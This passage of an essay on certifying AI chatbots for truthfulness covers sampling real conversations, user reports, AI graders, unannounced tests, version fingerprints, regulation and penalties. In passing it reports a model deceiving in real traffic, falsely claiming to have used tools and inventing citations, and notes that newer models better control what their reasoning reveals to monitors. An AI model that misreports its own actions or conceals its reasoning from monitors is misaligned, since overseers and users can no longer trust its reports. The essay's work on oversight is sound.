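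To detect this, the certifier could include unannounced types of question, preferably drawn from what people really ask. Developers might complain that this is unfair, but a certificate of truthfulness in ordinary use shouldn't depend on their knowing the types of question in advance. If a system gave false answers to 2% of the questions of announced types and 5% of the others, the certifier would have good evidence of tuning. It would need about 600 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

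## Can checks after release catch what the certificate missed?

A certifier has to examine the system in use to find out whether the developer released a different version from the one tested, changed the system later or tuned it to the kind of question on the test. Hidden test questions cannot reveal these faults.

### How many conversations to check

When Evans and colleagues propose searching early conversations for falsehoods, they have in mind perhaps the first few hundred after release. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the falsehoods are. If a share *p* of conversations contains a negligent falsehood, a random sample of *n* conversations includes at least one of them with probability

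1 − (1 − p)^n

If one conversation in 1,000 contains a falsehood, a sample of 300 conversations has only a 26% chance of including at least one falsehood. A sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Both figures assume that the checkers recognise every falsehood they read.

Common falsehoods are much easier to detect. Suppose a system stated falsehoods in 2% of its test conversations but does so in 5% of real ones, and the certifier raises an alarm if it finds falsehoods in at least 11 of 300 sampled real conversations. The certifier would catch this system almost 90% of the time, and would wrongly flag a system with a true rate of 2% only about 4% of the time. A few hundred conversations can therefore expose ordinary test-gaming, but not a rare and dangerous fault.

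A sample with no errors also doesn't rule out errors in the system's other answers. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026) describes an audit in which people checked 40 answers from a working public-service chatbot and found no invented numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extended up to 8.8%. Early users may differ from later ones, and the developer may update the system, so sampling has to continue for as long as the certificate is valid.

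### Errors in real conversations

Few studies have measured falsehoods in real use. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had people check 800 answers from 400 conversations that chatbot users held in 2023. Hallucinations appeared in 31.4% of them, but this included answers that did not address the question. About 20% contradicted known facts. The models are long out of date, so these figures are useful mainly as history.

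OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a larger-scale method. OpenAI had several models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web access, and an AI grader searched the web for errors in the answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
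| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. That figure counts whole answers to short factual questions, so it is not directly comparable with the 4.5% figure, which counts claims. But the contrast shows that a test can overstate the error rate in ordinary use as well as understate it.

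The rate of inaccuracy also depends on whether a check counts claims or conversations. An experiment on persuasive chatbots, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), included an accuracy check of 12,681 claims from 1,448 conversations. Only 4.3% of the claims scored 50 or below for accuracy, and more than half of those were borderline cases at exactly 50. Yet a quarter of the conversations contained at least one such claim, so a certifier could truthfully report either 4% or 25% for the same chatbot.

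Many conversations contain no factual claims to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 responses from real users' conversations. Only 12 made factual claims, and 9 of those contained an error. This sample is too small to estimate an error rate. But if the proportion of factual responses is typical, a sample of 300 would include only about 72 that a certifier could check.

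OpenAI has since become less informative about ordinary use. In December 2025, it still reported errors on representative prompts. The factuality results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on its August updates, come from three sets of prompts chosen to be difficult, and the company warns that they "do not reflect production prevalence". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested factuality only on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. Hard cases are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a user will encounter a falsehood. Because a developer can stop publishing a voluntary figure at any time, a certifier would need a right to random samples.

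### Reports from users

Users can report falsehoods, which requires little from the certifier and covers far more conversations than any sample. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with a system and one in 1,000 contains a falsehood. Even if users reported only 1% of these 10,000 falsehoods, the certifier would receive 100 reports a day, whereas a sample of 300 conversations would probably contain no falsehoods.

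Users report only the failures they notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It labelled 63% as containing some kind of failure, a broad category that included misunderstanding what the user wanted. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, which the paper calls an invisible failure, and only 12% were clearly visible. Most users had sent just one message, so they had little opportunity to object, but even in longer conversations half of the failures were invisible. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same prompts, but most of their failures were still of the invisible kind.

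The smaller study of 50 responses found two cases in which a user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the system until it made something up. A certifier that counted complaints would therefore underestimate convincing falsehoods, and might rate a system for experts worse than an equally inaccurate one for beginners. User reports are more useful for deciding which subjects to sample next. They can also supply questions for later tests. OpenAI, for example, checks whether new models repeat the errors that users flagged in old ones.

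### Deciding which statements are false

Someone still has to establish whether each sampled statement is true, and people are slow, sometimes disagree and make mistakes. The three annotators in the study by Ren and colleagues agreed only moderately about which answers contained hallucinations (Fleiss' kappa was 0.59). *GPT-5 System Card* reports that people and OpenAI's AI grader agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to have correctly spotted errors that people missed.

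AI checkers also raise many false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic checker compared medical answers with official guidelines and flagged 606 possible errors. Of these, 284 (47%) were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. Most of the rest involved differences between sources.

False alarms matter most when falsehoods are rare. Suppose that 3 of 3,000 conversations contain a falsehood, and that the checker finds all three but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 33 conversations, so publishing the raw count would overstate the number of conversations with falsehoods elevenfold. But a person can review 33 conversations in a day or two, whereas reading all 3,000 would take weeks. Automatic checks followed by human review are practical, though the reviewer won't see any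 falsehoods the checker missed.

A checker will miss some falsehoods because it shares the mistakes of the system it is checking. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* mentions "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable reference works repeat. A checker that searches the web for such a figure may find several sources that support it. Potts and Sudhof think their method may have worked partly because Claude Opus 4.6 was much more capable than the models whose conversations it labelled. A certifier monitoring the newest model may have no stronger model to check it with. It can use a checker from a different developer, but that helps only where the two models make different mistakes.

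The review standard can matter even more than the checker. *One note in three* (2026) describes a check of three AI systems that write notes of medical consultations. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A certifier would have to use the same standard in the original test and later checks, or it could mistake a stricter standard for a worse system.

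Some false claims are easy to check. A certifier can compare a system's claim that it searched the web or ran a calculation with the system's own log. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of a large sample of real traffic, including cases where it made false claims about using tools or invented citations. OpenAI found these cases with automatic monitors that read the model's reasoning. This method may become less effective because newer models are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals, but a certifier could still use a log to check whether the model had run a search.

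### Consent and privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels, so a certifier can't read whichever conversations it wants. Asking for consent protects users but can make the sample of conversations misleading. Suppose 20% of conversations concern health, law or money, and 8% of these contain a falsehood, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall rate is 3.2%. If users are reluctant to share the sensitive conversations, so that these make up only 5% of the sample, the certifier would measure 2.3%. It could correct for this if the developer disclosed what share of all conversations concerned each subject.

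Compensation might persuade more people to take part. The conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied came from WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. But people who accept such an offer may use a chatbot differently from those who pay for one.

Removing identifying details can also remove the evidence a checker needs. *One note in three* warns that a checker can't tell whether a medical note contains an invented name if every name has been blanked out. It proposes replacing each name with the same substitute in both the note and the record of the consultation.

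A certifier could avoid seeing most conversations by running its checking software on the developer's computers and receiving only totals and the disputed statements. It would then have to trust the developer to supply a random sample. As a partial check, it could have some conversations with the system through its own customer accounts and see whether they appeared in the sample about as often as random sampling would predict.

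### Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts

A certifier can also open customer accounts and ask its own questions, much as Europe's regulators measure cars' emissions on the road. This raises no privacy problem, and the certifier can choose questions whose answers it knows. These checks also test the finished product, whereas most benchmarks test the underlying model through an API, the interface programmers use.

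For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and sent the same questions to each chatbot and to the closest matching model through its API. They sent each question to both within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to explain any difference. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the gap between two successive versions of the model.

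A certifier that tested only through the API could therefore overstate the accuracy customers get. The researchers could not identify the cause, partly because companies generally don't reveal exactly which model version a chatbot uses. The researchers also turned off web search in ChatGPT and Claude, so ordinary users might get more accurate answers than the experiment suggests.

Such tests are feasible on a modest scale. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the companies' defences against automated use. At that rate, 1,000 questions take about 20 hours. A certifier would still want written permission to test, because a developer could otherwise block its accounts. It should also change accounts regularly, because a developer that recognised an account could give it better answers.

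The questions themselves may still look like a test. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found more hallucinations in conversations with people than in those with simulated users. The researchers attribute this to people's specific requests, such as a particular weather forecast or web link. But participants judged their own conversations while other people judged the simulated ones, which could explain part of the difference. Copying real users' questions, with their consent, would help.

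### Proving which version is running

Unannounced tests can show that a system behaves worse than the certified one, but not whether it is a different system. To check that, the certifier could use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The certifier records the code of the version it tested. A protected chip in the developer's computer calculates the code of the version running there and signs the result, and the user's software compares the two codes.

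This would catch a developer who tested one model and released another, if the chip is trustworthy. But the fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the answers, and a modern chatbot has many such parts. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT, an automatic router sent each question to a faster or a more thorough model, and smaller models took over when users reached their limits. OpenAI also kept retraining the router on data from real use. A fingerprint of one model would not have shown which model answered a question, while a fingerprint of the whole system would have changed each time OpenAI retrained the router.

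Names identify versions even less reliably than fingerprints do. Since August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" has meant one version in ChatGPT and an older one in OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Evans and colleagues suggest the simpler measure of having a company's AI systems sign their statements with a secret key. A signature would prove which company was responsible for a statement, but not which version of its system made it.

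### Which changes require a new test?

A certifier that retested a system after every change would never finish, so it needs a rule for which changes require a retest. The most developed rule is the US one for medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a device along with a plan for future changes to it. The FDA expects a plan for AI software to describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes need a new review.

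A truthfulness certifier could adopt the same approach. For example, it could let a developer update its search index every week if the falsehood rate on 1,000 new questions stayed below 3%, but require a full test whenever the developer replaced the model or the router. The main weakness is that the developer runs the agreed tests itself. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on the company's usual tests, so it might have satisfied such a plan. Random sampling would still be needed to catch faults that neither side had anticipated.

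The EU's AI Act contains a similar rule as part of a broader system of monitoring. It applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in some products that already need safety approval. Providers of these systems must:

- collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life (Article 72),
- report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them (Article 73),
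- have the system assessed again after a substantial modification, with an exception for changes that the provider specified in advance for a system that keeps learning (Article 43).

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

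General chatbots are mostly outside these rules. A chatbot can become high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the listed uses, but not simply because someone asks it a medical or legal question. The Act separately requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. But a serious incident means something like a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a wrong answer about tax would rarely qualify. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems, without an outside certifier.

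*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a stricter scheme for the most advanced AI, modelled on US aircraft certification. A regulator would have to approve each model before release and would specify the safety measures required afterwards. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a firm could evade the scheme by using an unapproved model, for example inside the company. Internal use would be less of a concern for a truthfulness certifier, which would focus mainly on what the public receives.

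### Expiry dates and a public register

An expiry date limits the damage when every other check fails. If a fault appears at a random point in a certificate's term and only the renewal test reveals it, the fault goes undetected for half the term on average. That is six months for a one-year certificate and six weeks for a three-month one. AIUC-1 requires tests for hallucinations every three months.

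Under Article 44 of the AI Act, certificates can last up to four years for the uses listed in the Act and five for regulated products. Either would be far too long for a chatbot. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and replaced it in ChatGPT in August, so even a one-year certificate issued that April would have remained valid for months after the system was replaced.

The expiry or withdrawal of a certificate protects users only if they can find out about it. A public register could list each certificate's version, test date, measured error rate, scope and current status, including any suspension. Evans and colleagues hope that software will check certificates automatically, so users don't have to. The EU is building a public database of high-risk systems that will include certificates' expiry dates and show whether a provider has recalled a system.

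The certifier would also have to use the register to correct its own mistakes. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's published scores on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. It recorded the change in a public log, and a certifier should do the same.

### Acting before the harm spreads

Monitoring finds falsehoods only after someone has received them. Suppose a system gives 10 million factual answers a day, and an update raises its falsehood rate from 2% to 5%. Users then receive 300,000 extra falsehoods a day. If the certifier takes a week to detect the change and two more weeks to act, users receive 6.3 million extra falsehoods in total.

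Gradual release would reduce this number considerably. If the developer first gave the update to 1% of users, they would see about 21,000 extra falsehoods during a week of sampling. Developers already run such trials. OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's deception rate in one, and in an early trial of GPT-5, sycophancy was lower than with GPT-4o by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. But the users who tried the faulty GPT-4o update liked it, so a certifier should check the facts in the answers rather than rely on user satisfaction.

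A certifier that finds a fault may be reluctant to withdraw the certificate, because it would lose a client and reveal that its own test may have failed. TRUSTe reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. The AI Act requires certifiers to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. A truthfulness scheme could go further and specify in advance which results require these measures, so that the certifier has no discretion to ignore a bad result.

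The first alarm should lead to a larger sample, and suspension should follow only if that sample confirms the problem. With the alarm described earlier, a system that meets its stated rate has a 4% chance of failing any one check. If the certifier checked every month, 39% of such systems would fail at least once a year by chance. During a suspension, the developer could return to the last certified version, so that customers who depend on the system don't lose it.

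### Making compliance worthwhile

A developer may also break the rules deliberately, for instance by replacing the certified version with a cheaper one. Let G be what it gains, d the probability of detection, P the penalty and V the value of the certificate it would lose. The developer does better by complying only if

d × (P + V) > G

If a company gains €20 million by breaking the rules and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty and the lost certificate must together cost it more than €100 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. The AI Act's maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That maximum reaches €100 million only for companies with a turnover of at least about €3.3 billion.

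Better monitoring can achieve the same deterrence with a smaller penalty. If the certifier checks every month and each check independently has a 20% chance of detecting the violation, the chance of detection within a year is 93%, and the necessary penalty falls to about €21.5 million. But losing the certificate deters a developer only if the certificate matters to customers or under the law. Where it doesn't, V is close to zero and deterrence has to come from fines.

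Penalties should also be lower for developers that report a harmful update than for those that hide one. A developer that reports the update within a day saves users from most of the falsehoods it would have caused. If the fine is the same either way, the developer has a reason to stay silent and hope that the certifier's next sample misses the update.
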